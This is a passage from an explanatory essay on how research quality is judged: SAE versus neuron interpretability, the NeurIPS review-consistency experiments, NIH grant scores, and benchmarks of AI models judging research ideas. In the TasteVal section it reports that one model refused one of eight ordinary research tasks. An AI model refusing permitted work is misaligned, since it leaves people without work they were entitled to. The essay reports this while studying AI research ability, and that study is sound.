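Simpler tools could often do the same. An ordinary probe also revealed the grammar errors, and searching text by meaning was competitive with SAEs in the hidden-goal exercise. But Kantamneni and Engels found SAEs considerably easier to use for this work, partly because a public website already let people browse the latents. They also think their simpler method might miss a flaw that was only the second or third most important pattern in a dataset.

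In reply to the December plan, one critic rejected choosing problems by their expected impact. The critic argued that it is nearly impossible to identify in advance how the most important breakthroughs will have an impact. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had their theories. If they had considered only plans likely to have an impact within ten years, they might have worked on something else. In the critic's view, asking researchers to trace their impact turns them away from the open-ended curiosity that produces deep science.

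Others in the discussion answered that most progress comes from small improvements. Google DeepMind agrees with the critic that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks that too many already do, because they enjoy it, and that the hard part is telling great ideas from the rest.

Newton and Darwin are also a clear case of hindsight selection, since the comparison leaves out the curious people who spent decades on theories that led nowhere. The critic's argument is about foreseeing a theory's uses, not checking whether it is true. Newton could test his theory against the orbits of planets long before anyone built a satellite. Google DeepMind allows this kind of test too, since it accepts any falsifiable prediction as a check on a claim about how a model works. SAE researchers had a plausible story about impact from the start, but for much of 2024 they had no comparable test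 of whether the latents were right.

### Were the neurons tangled in the first place?

In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* questioned the reason for building SAEs. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who helped find some of the original evidence for superposition with Chris Olah in 2019, argues in the paper that they misread it. They had seen a car feature spread into several dog neurons and thought the network was storing it there to read out later. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network reads it out, and knows of no second published circuit of that kind.

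Cammarata also retrained Inception v1 with design improvements that have since become common, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that made sense to people rose from almost none to 99 to 100%. Networks across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly understandable. The smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, whereas superposition would have predicted neurons that combined unrelated concepts.

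In a preliminary estimate from Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and finds that roughly 90% of these halves have one main function. Another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, and the median neuron in *Towards Monosemanticity* scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

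Whether a neuron has one job or several depends largely on what counts as related. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", and calls this growth by related steps "recursive generalization". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" might call the neuron polysemantic. But a loose enough definition of "related" could make almost any neuron seem to have one job, and Cammarata warns against treating the 90% figure as precise.

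Other researchers have found support for neurons using measures that depend less on such judgements. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAEs do. In Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in part of another Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neurons would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which made the test easier. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons really are polysemantic.

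*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, looks at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the Bible, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that when a fact depends on many neurons, those neurons usually represent related concepts.

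According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Both criticisms are about how much remains unexplained, which could be a great deal even if every neuron were easy to describe.

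*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) gave a more specific reply, repeating Goodfire's switching-off experiment on 23 open models. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9% fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Clear labels on 286,000 neurons would not by themselves explain how the neurons work together.

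testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that the field set out to explain and anticipate unexpected, harmful behaviour. Neurons that look tidy on ordinary text may be less tidy in the unusual situations that matter for this purpose. Google DeepMind's tests of SAEs made a related point, since methods that did equally well on familiar prompts came apart on unfamiliar ones.

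### Wrong premise, wrong measure or abandoned too early

If Cammarata is right, SAEs were meant to solve a problem that neurons mostly did not have. The premise was reasonable in 2023, when researchers could interpret very few neurons even with the best available tools. But the dispute is about individual neurons, and the SAEs in the DeepMind tests worked on the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in that stream but not in the neurons, because there is more need to compress information in the stream. If she is right, separating mixed concepts was still a real problem where many researchers applied SAEs. It is therefore plausible that the premise was wrong for neurons, but unproven that it was wrong for the method as a whole.

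The case that the field used the wrong measure is stronger, and it doesn't depend on who is right about neurons. Eight SAE designs got better at copying activations with few latents, but showed no clear gain on 113 practical tasks. Linear probes were already several years old in 2023, so a team could have run a comparison like the one by Kantamneni and colleagues soon after the first SAE paper. That would not have settled whether SAEs could ever work, but it would have shown early that reconstruction and sparsity were a poor guide to practical usefulness.

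It is harder to judge whether researchers gave up too soon. Smith and colleagues admit that they can't easily tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one, and they were encouraged that Matryoshka SAEs, the newest of the eight designs, reduced some known faults. They still recommend SAEs for exploring puzzling behaviour. Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction as DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. With both teams turning to nearer-term goals, a good idea for a better SAE may go untried.

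A fair test of SAEs would have to measure discovery. Kantamneni and Engels suggest a benchmark in which people have a short time to find out what is wrong with a dataset or a model, where an SAE's ready-made list of latents might save them hours. By late 2026, SAEs would also have to beat plain neurons on such a benchmark. In November, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced that the website, long the main place to browse SAE latents, had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons, which need no extra training, helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in altered models. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, a weakness SAEs had also shown.

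## The NeurIPS 2014 experiment: whether reviewers can spot papers that will matter

Experienced researchers can judge work directly when their field's measures may be misleading. In machine learning this happens mostly at conferences, where reviewers score each paper and senior researchers called area chairs recommend which to accept. Employers and funders treat acceptance at a leading conference as a sign of good research. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the programme chairs of NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, tested whether a second committee would accept the same papers. Years later, they checked whether papers with higher review scores had been cited more often.

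### The same papers before two committees

NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014. As Lawrence (2024) recounts in *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, the chairs sent 170 of them to two committees. They split the 1,474 reviewers and 92 area chairs in half, mostly at random, but assigned some people by hand so that each half had experts in every area. Four papers dropped out before a final decision. The table shows what happened to the other 166.

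| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%. Before reviewing began, Cortes had predicted 25% and Lawrence 20%. The rate of disagreement was higher among accepted papers, about half of which a second committee would have rejected. Committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted, and Committee 1 rejected 22 of the 44 that Committee 2 accepted.

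Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of all submissions, and each would reject 75% of the papers the other accepted. The real committees agreed clearly more often than that, though the sample was small. Lawrence estimates that between 38% and 64% of the accepted papers would be accepted again if the review were rerun.

In 2021 a new group of chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers. The conference had grown more than fivefold, and many researchers thought that its reviewing had become noisier. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report almost the same result as in 2014. The committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%), and each rejected, on average, 50.6% of the papers the other accepted. The new design also improved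 on the old one by not telling area chairs which papers were duplicates, which they had known in 2014.

Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. The chairs showed the area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. In 48% of the responses, they said the paper could have gone either way, and in 45% they stood by their own committee's decision. Only 7% said the other committee had been right. The responses covered fewer than half of the disputed papers. Some authors also made the comparison less fair by replying in detail only to the committee that gave them higher scores.

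### What a review score contains

Cortes and Lawrence wanted to know how much of a score depends on the paper and how much on the person who reads it. They modelled the score that reviewer *j* gives to paper *i* as a sum of three parts:

*y*ᵢⱼ = *f*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *f*ᵢ is the quality that all the paper's reviewers see, *b*ⱼ is the reviewer's general leniency, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the reviewer's individual opinion of this paper. If a paper's shared quality is 6, and its reviewer usually scores half a point too high and likes this paper half a point more than others do, the score is 7.

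The chairs fitted the model to all the conference's scores, about 6,000 of them, and estimated the variance of each part, a measure of how widely it is spread. The variance was 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for individual opinion. Organisers can partly correct for leniency, because each reviewer scores several papers. Of what remains, the share that reviewers have in common is

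1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50

Half of the variation between scores is therefore individual opinion, which Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, call subjective.

Even this estimate may overstate how much reviewers agree. Each paper had about three reviews, and averaging them cuts the variance from individual opinion to 1.27 / 3, or about 0.42. If the model were right, the two committees' average scores should have had a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 0.42) = 0.75. The actual correlation, after correcting for leniency, was 0.55. Lawrence takes a correlation of about 50% as support for the even split, but that correlation is between average scores, while the split applies to single scores. A correlation of 0.55 between averages would put the shared part of a single score nearer 30%.

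A likely reason for the gap is that reviewers discuss a paper before they settle on their scores. If discussion brings their scores closer together, the model counts their consensus as paper quality. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) warns about this in an analysis of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) found that the correlation between two reviews of the same paper at ICLR 2025 rose from 0.15 before discussion to 0.33 afterwards. But at NeurIPS 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 afterwards.

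### Scores and citations

In 2021 Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers submitted in 2014. They searched for the 1,264 rejected papers and found 680. Other conferences and journals had published 427 of these, and the rest were available only as preprints or files online. The 584 they didn't find may have changed their titles or never appeared.

Across all the papers, higher scores went with more citations. But presenting a paper at NeurIPS probably brings it citations whatever its quality, so the chairs looked at accepted and rejected papers separately. They used the logarithm of the citation count, which keeps a few very highly cited papers from dominating. The correlation between score and citations was only 0.05 among accepted papers, which they describe as no correlation, and 0.22 among rejected papers. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations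 than all but two of the accepted ones.

The reviewers had also rated each paper's likely impact, giving a 2 to work different enough from typical submissions to have a major impact on some of the community and a 1 to incremental work. Among accepted papers, the correlation between these ratings and citations was 0.16, which is weak but higher than for the quality scores. The two committees also agreed less about impact than about quality, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.54 respectively.

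Oddly, the best predictor of citations was reviewers' confidence, with a correlation of 0.25. Lawrence suggests that an elegant idea or a clear explanation makes reviewers more confident and also attracts citations. If so, a reviewer's confidence is useful evidence about the paper, even though the reviewer meant it as a comment on the review.

Lawrence repeated the comparison with citations up to May 2024, nearly ten years after the conference, and still found very little correlation among accepted papers and a slight one among rejected papers. He concludes that NeurIPS seems to be "good at judging technical skill, but not impact", and compares its papers to the intricate but impractical knives that apprentices in Sheffield made to prove their skill.

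### Why a narrow range hides a relationship

Part of the difference between accepted and rejected papers comes from a statistical effect called range restriction. Suppose 16 papers have scores from 1 to 16, and each paper's later influence is 10 plus its score, with 6 points added or subtracted by luck. The conference accepts the four with the highest scores.

| Scores | Influence of each paper | Average influence |
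|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 17, 6, 7, 20 | 12.5 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | 21, 10, 11, 24 | 16.5 |
| 9, 10, 11, 12 | 25, 14, 15, 28 | 20.5 |
| 13, 14, 15, 16 (accepted) | 29, 18, 19, 32 | 24.5 |

The correlation between score and influence is 0.61 across all 16 papers but only 0.18 among the four accepted ones. Luck matters equally in every row, but the accepted papers' scores differ by at most three points, so 12-point swings from luck obscure the relationship between score and influence. Someone who saw only the last row might think the reviewers knew almost nothing, although the group they chose had twice the average influence of the bottom group.

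How much of the NeurIPS result this explains can be estimated with a standard formula. If the correlation across all papers is *r*, and selection leaves a fraction *u* of the original spread in scores (their standard deviation), the correlation in the selected group is

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If scores follow a bell curve, *u* is about 0.49 for the top quarter and 0.73 for the rest. Leaving out the top quarter also narrows the range of scores, so the correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers implies a correlation of about 0.30 across all papers. Putting 0.30 and 0.49 into the formula gives a correlation of about 0.15 among accepted papers. This estimate is rough because area chairs do not decide by score alone, and the 584 missing papers might have changed the correlation among rejected ones.

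The observed figure was 0.05, but with only 414 accepted papers it could easily be off by 0.1 in either direction. The expected 0.15 is at the edge of that range. So the 2014 data don't show that scores are useless among accepted papers, but they also can't rule out that reviewers really get worse at telling papers apart near the top.

Larger samples suggest that review scores are only weakly related to citations. Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, compared average review scores with citations per month for thousands of accepted papers. The correlation was between 0.085 and 0.103 at NeurIPS from 2021 to 2023, and between 0.12 and 0.19 at ICLR from 2018 to 2023. A correlation of 0.1 means that scores account for about 1% of the variation in logged citations.

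Range restriction is a good defence against the charge that reviewers cannot judge papers at all, but it does not help a prize committee or an employer choose among accepted papers, because they have to choose within the narrow range.

Citations are also a noisy measure of influence, which weakens any correlation. But noise cannot be the whole explanation, because authors' rankings of their own papers predicted citations better than review scores did. Conferences have asked researchers with several submissions to rank them, and *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) cites a finding by Su and colleagues that the papers authors ranked highest received twice as many citations as those they ranked lowest. Authors know more about their work than a reviewer can learn in a few hours, though they may also promote their favourites more. Even so, in a survey at NeurIPS 2021, co-authors disagreed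 about the relative merits of their joint papers about a third of the time.

### Judging work that nobody has done yet

Grant reviewers have to judge a plan without the results that NeurIPS reviewers can see. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives each proposal a percentile score, where lower is better, and funds the best-scoring ones.

In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016), Fang, Bowen and Casadevall examined 102,740 NIH grants awarded from 1980 to 2008 with percentile scores of 20 or better, the range in which the agency now makes most of its choices. The scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in grant productivity. When one grant was picked at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with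 a perfect score of zero, 17% led to no citations.

Even that 1% may overstate how well reviewers predicted citations. Papers published in 2004 received about twice as many citations as those from 1980, while funding became more competitive, so later grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. The agency also sometimes funded proposals with worse scores late in the year and gave them smaller budgets, which could have reduced their output.

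Li and Agha had earlier analyzed more than 130,000 grants and found that better scores consistently went with more publications and citations. The two results are compatible because Li and Agha included many grants with scores above 40, too poor to have any chance of funding today, so their reviewers had a wide range of proposals to tell apart. Fang and colleagues used the same dataset but looked only at the grants with the best scores.

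Both grant studies leave out the proposals that the agency turned down, because nobody knows what those researchers would have produced with the money. The grant figures therefore can't show how many excellent ideas reviewers missed. The conference data are better in this respect, since many rejected papers appeared elsewhere. The grant figures also can't show that judging a proposal is harder than judging a paper, because the grant and conference studies measured different outcomes in different fields.

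### Rejecting weak work and ranking strong work

Reviewers do seem able to filter out weak work. Their scores predicted citations among rejected papers and productivity across the full range of grants. In 2021, a paper rejected by one NeurIPS committee had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 22.7% if the decisions had been random. But reviewers still reject some good papers, such as one from 2014 that became more famous than nearly all the accepted ones.

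Reviewers are much worse at picking out the best papers. NeurIPS gives a few accepted papers a talk or a "spotlight". In 2021, one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for these and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only three. Committees may also consider which papers would interest a broad audience, so the choice doesn't depend on quality alone. But Beygelzimer and colleagues found that a more selective conference would probably make more arbitrary decisions, because a second committee would accept a smaller share of the papers it chose.

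Growth has made selection harder at ICLR, which had 40,458 papers under review for 2027. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the conference using the first-round ratings and an acceptance rate of 32%. A rerun with new reviewers would accept 47% of the papers accepted the first time. A paper that many independent reviewers would rank in the top tenth had a one in four chance of rejection, up from about one in eight in 2023. Most of the deterioration since 2026 came from fewer reviews per paper and a rating scale with only four levels. The typical rejected paper still ranked far below the typical accepted one.

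These figures are for scores before discussion. Huang used final scores from ICLR between 2017 and 2025 to estimate that two committees would disagree on 20 to 25% of papers, with no clear trend over time. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment, it somewhat underestimated the disagreement.

Fang and colleagues propose that funders stop trying to rank the strongest proposals. Reviewers would identify the top 20%, and the funder would choose among those at random or according to its priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for one type of grant. The main evidence against a pure lottery is that grants with scores of 2 or better received significantly more citations than the rest, so reviewers may recognise a few exceptional proposals.

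More agreement between reviewers would not necessarily lead to a better choice of papers. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated how ICLR reviewers changed their scores after discussion, but gave the simulated reviewers no new information. The reviewers agreed more but chose worse papers. In the simulation for 2025, the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real discussions can also correct mistakes, an effect the simulation left out.

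Lawrence argues that a consistently wrong system would be far worse than an inconsistent one. If one committee rejects a paper by bad luck, its authors can submit it to another conference, as many did after 2014. But if most researchers undervalue a kind of work, as most computer-vision researchers undervalued collecting data when Li began ImageNet, adding reviewers would make its rejection more certain.

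## AI models that judge research ideas: what their scores measure

Human reviewers can filter out weak papers, but their scores barely predict which accepted papers others will cite. Since 2025, several teams have tested whether AI models can judge research better, and whether they can do so before the work is done. AI agents can propose hundreds of ideas, far more than researchers can test, so a reliable way to sort them would save a lot of time and computing.

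*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. No existing test covers all of this. Most tests have a model pick the better of two options, so the meaning of a high score depends on how the researchers decided which option was better.

### Which idea will score higher on a benchmark

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models descriptions of two competing methods, such as two ways to jailbreak a language model, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They took the methods and results from papers at leading AI conferences and paired only methods that the same paper had compared. The method that won on more benchmarks counted as the better one. They used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. At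 least one method in each test pair had appeared after June 2024, when the training data of their main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, ended.

Their system combined a search tool for older papers with a version of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on the 6,000 pairs. It picked the better method in 77% of the test pairs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 picked the better method in about 51%, which Wen and colleagues call no better than guessing.

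The scoring complicates that comparison. Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so the team asked each question twice, swapping the options the second time, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. A model that guessed separately each time would score 25%, and one that guessed once and kept the same answer would score 50%. A model that gave the same answer both times on 80% of the pairs and was right on 64% of those would also score 51%, so the untrained model may have had some real ability.

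To compare the system with humans, Wen and colleagues asked 25 language-processing researchers to judge 45 pairs, with five people judging each pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance, while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The experts didn't agree much either. Each voted with the majority about 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five guessed at random.

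A lead of seven pairs is too small to establish that the system beats experts in general. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, much less time than most people spend thinking about their own projects. When the team kept only the best expert on each topic, the human score rose to 60%, but this overstates human performance because the team chose those experts by their results on the same pairs.

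The researchers also tested the system on unpublished work. An earlier study had collected 35 ideas for prompting language models, about half from an AI agent and half from human experts, and researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. The system correctly predicted whether the new idea would beat an existing method in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. Always predicting failure might also have done well, depending on how many of the ideas failed.

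Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used much smaller models in a follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They built 11,488 pairs from the public leaderboards of the now-closed website Papers with Code and fine-tuned an open model with 8 billion parameters. It scored 77.1%, against 61.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 without fine-tuning. The small model was right on 71% of the pairs where the two methods had similar results and on about 85% of those with larger gaps.

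The training and test pairs came from the same years, so the models were not predicting later work. No model reached 50% on 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, with results reported in 2024 or later. GPT-5 scored 46%. The best small model scored 67.5% on the test pairs from Wen and colleagues. Mule and colleagues compare this with the 51% that GPT-4.1 scored before fine-tuning, but GPT-4.1 scored 77% after fine-tuning.

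The small model that did best on both of these outside tests also gave some of the weakest reasons. Its explanations became shorter during training, and it often argued that one idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. Training GPT-4.1 to reason before answering lowered its score to 48%. A researcher could use such a system to sort ideas but would learn little about why one idea is better.

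All these systems predict local success. The benchmark is given in the question, so the scores don't measure whether it is worth doing well on. Wen and colleagues filtered out papers about "rethinking" or "understanding" a subject because such papers don't compare methods. The filter would probably have excluded Gilmer's critique of the rules for adversarial examples. The labels come from published results, which can be wrong. A system trained on the original results for the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke would have learned that those defences worked.

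### Which paper will collect more citations

Citations at least depend on more than one benchmark. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define a paper's impact as the total number of citations it can expect to receive:

*I*(*p*) = E[*c*₁] + E[*c*₂] + E[*c*₃] + …

Here *c*₁ is the number of new citations that paper *p* receives in its first year, *c*₂ is the number in its second, and so on, and E is the expected value. The sum covers all future years, and a citation in the twentieth year counts as much as one in the first. In practice, the team had to use the citations papers had received so far.

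The dataset contains 720,341 pairs of papers published through 2024. The two papers in a pair come from the same subfield and appeared at about the same time, so a model can't succeed by favouring older papers or busier fields. In each pair, one paper has at least 8 more citations than the other, and the gap is at least 30% of the more-cited paper's total. A gap of 8 is therefore large enough for papers with 20 and 12 citations, where it is 40% of the larger total, but not for papers with 30 and 22, where it is only 27%. The model reads both titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning and picks a paper, and reinforcement learning rewards it for picking the more-cited one.

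On 1,000 test pairs, the team's 30-billion-parameter model scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4, a general model from OpenAI, scored 81.6% without special training. The difference is 11 pairs, too few to mean much. GPT-5.4 did better on computer science papers, with 87.5% against 83.5%, possibly because 83% of the trained model's training pairs came from physics. The trained model's gains also held when the team compared papers linked to the same researcher, so it does more than recognise famous authors.

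These scores look far better than the record of conference reviewers, but the model had an easier task. In every test pair, one paper had at most half as many citations as the other, while reviewers often have to choose between papers of similar merit.

Tong and colleagues print some of the model's reasoning, including its comparison of two papers from January 2018. One introduces PU-Net, a neural network that adds missing points to three-dimensional scans, and the other introduces Open3D, a software library for three-dimensional data. The model correctly chose Open3D, reasoning that people cite libraries "as standard references in many papers that use the library", while a single method interests a smaller group.

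This argument is good evidence about citations but poor evidence about influence on ideas. A researcher who cites Open3D may have used it only to load and display a scan, and could have done the same study with another library, while one who cites PU-Net may have built a new network on its design. The label counts each of these as one citation, so it can't distinguish a useful tool from an idea that changed what people worked on. The model's reasoning also mentions that Open3D had more than 10,000 citations by 2025. Whether or not that figure is accurate, the model was using information from after 2018 that nobody could have had when the two papers appeared.

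In another pair, the model preferred a paper with a new benchmark and a new method to an overview of YOLOv11, a popular program for finding objects in pictures, because the overview only reviewed an existing system. Many researchers would approve of that choice, but it was marked wrong because the overview had more citations. Training on labels like this teaches a model to prefer the overview. In a pair from 2025, the model correctly chose Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models, partly because of their "brand power".

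The team then used a smaller version of the judge to train a second model to propose follow-up ideas for a paper. The second model writes several ideas for each paper, the judge compares them in pairs, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The larger of two models trained this way beat its untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons, as decided by three other language models. Nobody carried out the ideas. This training pushes a model towards anything that predicts citations, which may include fashionable topics as well as good questions.

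### Would a citation-trained judge have backed ImageNet?

An AI judge trained today would almost certainly rank the 2009 ImageNet paper above nearly every other paper from that year, but only because its training data covers the paper's later influence. A fair test would need a judge trained only on text from 2009 or earlier.

By the formal definition of impact, such a judge should have chosen ImageNet, since the paper eventually collected tens of thousands of citations. But real labels depend on when the citations are counted. To test their model on later work, Tong and colleagues counted citations in July 2026 for papers from 2025, which were then about seven to nineteen months old. At that age, the ImageNet paper could have had fewer citations than one about a popular hand-designed feature, and the judge would have learned to rate work on huge datasets poorly. The team acknowledges that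 citations can miss work that people recognise late.

A judge might still have given the ImageNet paper good odds against an average computer-vision paper. Researchers already shared and cited datasets such as Caltech 101, so the judge could have learned that datasets collect citations, just as the real one learned that software does. But the score would have reflected the paper's likely use as a standard reference, not Li's argument that a lack of data was holding the field back.

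The judge would have been even less useful in 2007, when Li was deciding whether to start, because it compares finished abstracts and she had only a plan. A judge trained on her colleagues' citations would probably also have reflected their preference for models over data, so it probably would not have scored her project well, even if it might have scored the finished paper well.

### Which experiments to run

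The TasteVal benchmark tests a different skill, which is deciding what experiments to run. Jaffe and Sherburn give the model a problem, some data and 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia chip used for AI. The model describes an experiment, and a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The first model then decides what to try next. Because Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code for every model tested, differences in results should mostly reflect differences in judgement.

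The benchmark has 8 tasks. The team recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and at least two attempted each task with the same programmer and the same budget. The best human attempt on each task became the standard for comparison, and the team scored models by a compute multiplier:

multiplier = chip hours the expert needed to reach a score ÷ chip hours the model needed to reach it

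Suppose the expert uses all 40 hours and the model reaches the expert's final score after 20. The multiplier is 40/20 = 2, so good choices of experiment had the same effect as doubling the available time. If the model does worse than the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. If the expert passed that score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The team combines tasks with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 and 0.25 average to 1.

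The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, meaning it needed roughly 17 hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, or from 35 hours down to 9. It is wide because results varied greatly between tasks and Opus 5.5 attempted only seven of the eight, refusing the other. An attempt cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for a human expert.

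The multiplier measures how quickly a model catches up with an expert, but not how far it then gets ahead. On TasteVal, the leading models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, measured against the experts', has taken almost 15 months to double. Experts were also better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts began by repeating the same experiment to measure how much its score varied, and ignored later improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

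In all of these tasks, someone else had chosen the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the real tasks secret, but they published an unused example. In it, the researcher must select 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, and the score is a small model's average prediction error across the languages. Whoever wrote the task had decided that this was worth improving, that Zulu should count as much as German, and that results from a small model would be informative. A model could choose excellent experiments without considering any of these decisions.

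One variant of the benchmark comes a little closer to testing problem choice. In four of the tasks, the team hid the scoring rule, so the model had to find its own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and no expert attempted this version, so it's unclear whether people would have done better. The models usually built their own tests. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly took its test data from its training data, and the results often predicted the real score poorly. Choosing a good measure of progress is part of choosing a problem, and these results suggest that it is difficult for current models.

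This limit matters for forecasts of AI progress. When the team put their growth rate into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. That calculation assumes that the parts of taste the benchmark leaves out, including problem choice, improve as fast as the parts it covers. The team calls the result a naive extrapolation and lists the benchmark's incomplete coverage among the reasons the date may be too early.

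### Inventing a method

Other tests measure whether models can come up with something new once they have a problem. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the models' submissions by how far each went beyond published work. Some tuned a known recipe, some combined known parts in a new way, and a few changed one of the parts. None contained an entirely new part, but neither did the human experts' submissions, of which 20% tuned a recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% changed a part. The result therefore doesn't distinguish the models' ability to invent from the experts'. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough to invent a method, or these tasks may not require a new one.

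The AI company Prime Intellect ran a more open-ended contest in which agents had to train a small language model to a set accuracy in as few steps as possible. The agents started with a training script that needed 3,290 steps and the information that a better method existed, but they had to find the improvements themselves. The latest claimed record was 2,600 steps. The winning improvements were changes to the optimiser, the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training, such as limits on the size of each adjustment. Here too, the organisers had set the goal and the measure of success.

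### Which direction to take next

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, come closer to problem choice by asking models to choose a project's next step. They made 80 questions from 19 machine-learning papers dated December 2025 to February 2026. Each question gives the project's goal and main results, followed by two possible next steps, one recommended in the paper and one taken from a similar paper. A language model reworded both in the same style to remove obvious clues.

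The authors' recommendation is the reference answer, but Trehan and Chopra don't treat it as the best direction. The alternative is a real proposal by other researchers and may be better. The score therefore measures agreement with the authors, and nobody has checked which direction would have led to more progress.

Eight models chose the authors' option on 45.0% to 67.5% of the questions regardless of the order in which the options appeared. They consistently chose the alternative on another 15.0% to 36.2%, and on the rest their choice changed with the order. In one question where both choices are defensible, a project had found an efficient way to adapt a language model without changing its weights. The authors wanted to build the method into existing software, which Gemini 3 Pro also considered the most practical step. GPT-5.2 Pro preferred to test whether the method worked more widely,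 because it considered the authors' plan mere engineering.

Always choosing the option closer in wording and meaning to the project description would have scored 80%, higher than any of the eight models, because the authors' recommendation was the closer option in 64 of the 80 questions. A high score would therefore not necessarily show taste. In a small pilot, ten people answered some of the questions and chose the authors' direction 61.1% of the time. The team doesn't compare this with the models' scores because each person saw the options in only one order.

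On 24 of the 80 questions, at least four of the eight models consistently rejected the authors' choice, and most of these preferences held when the researchers reworded the question. If many laboratories took advice from such models, their projects might shift in the same direction, whether or not it was a good one.

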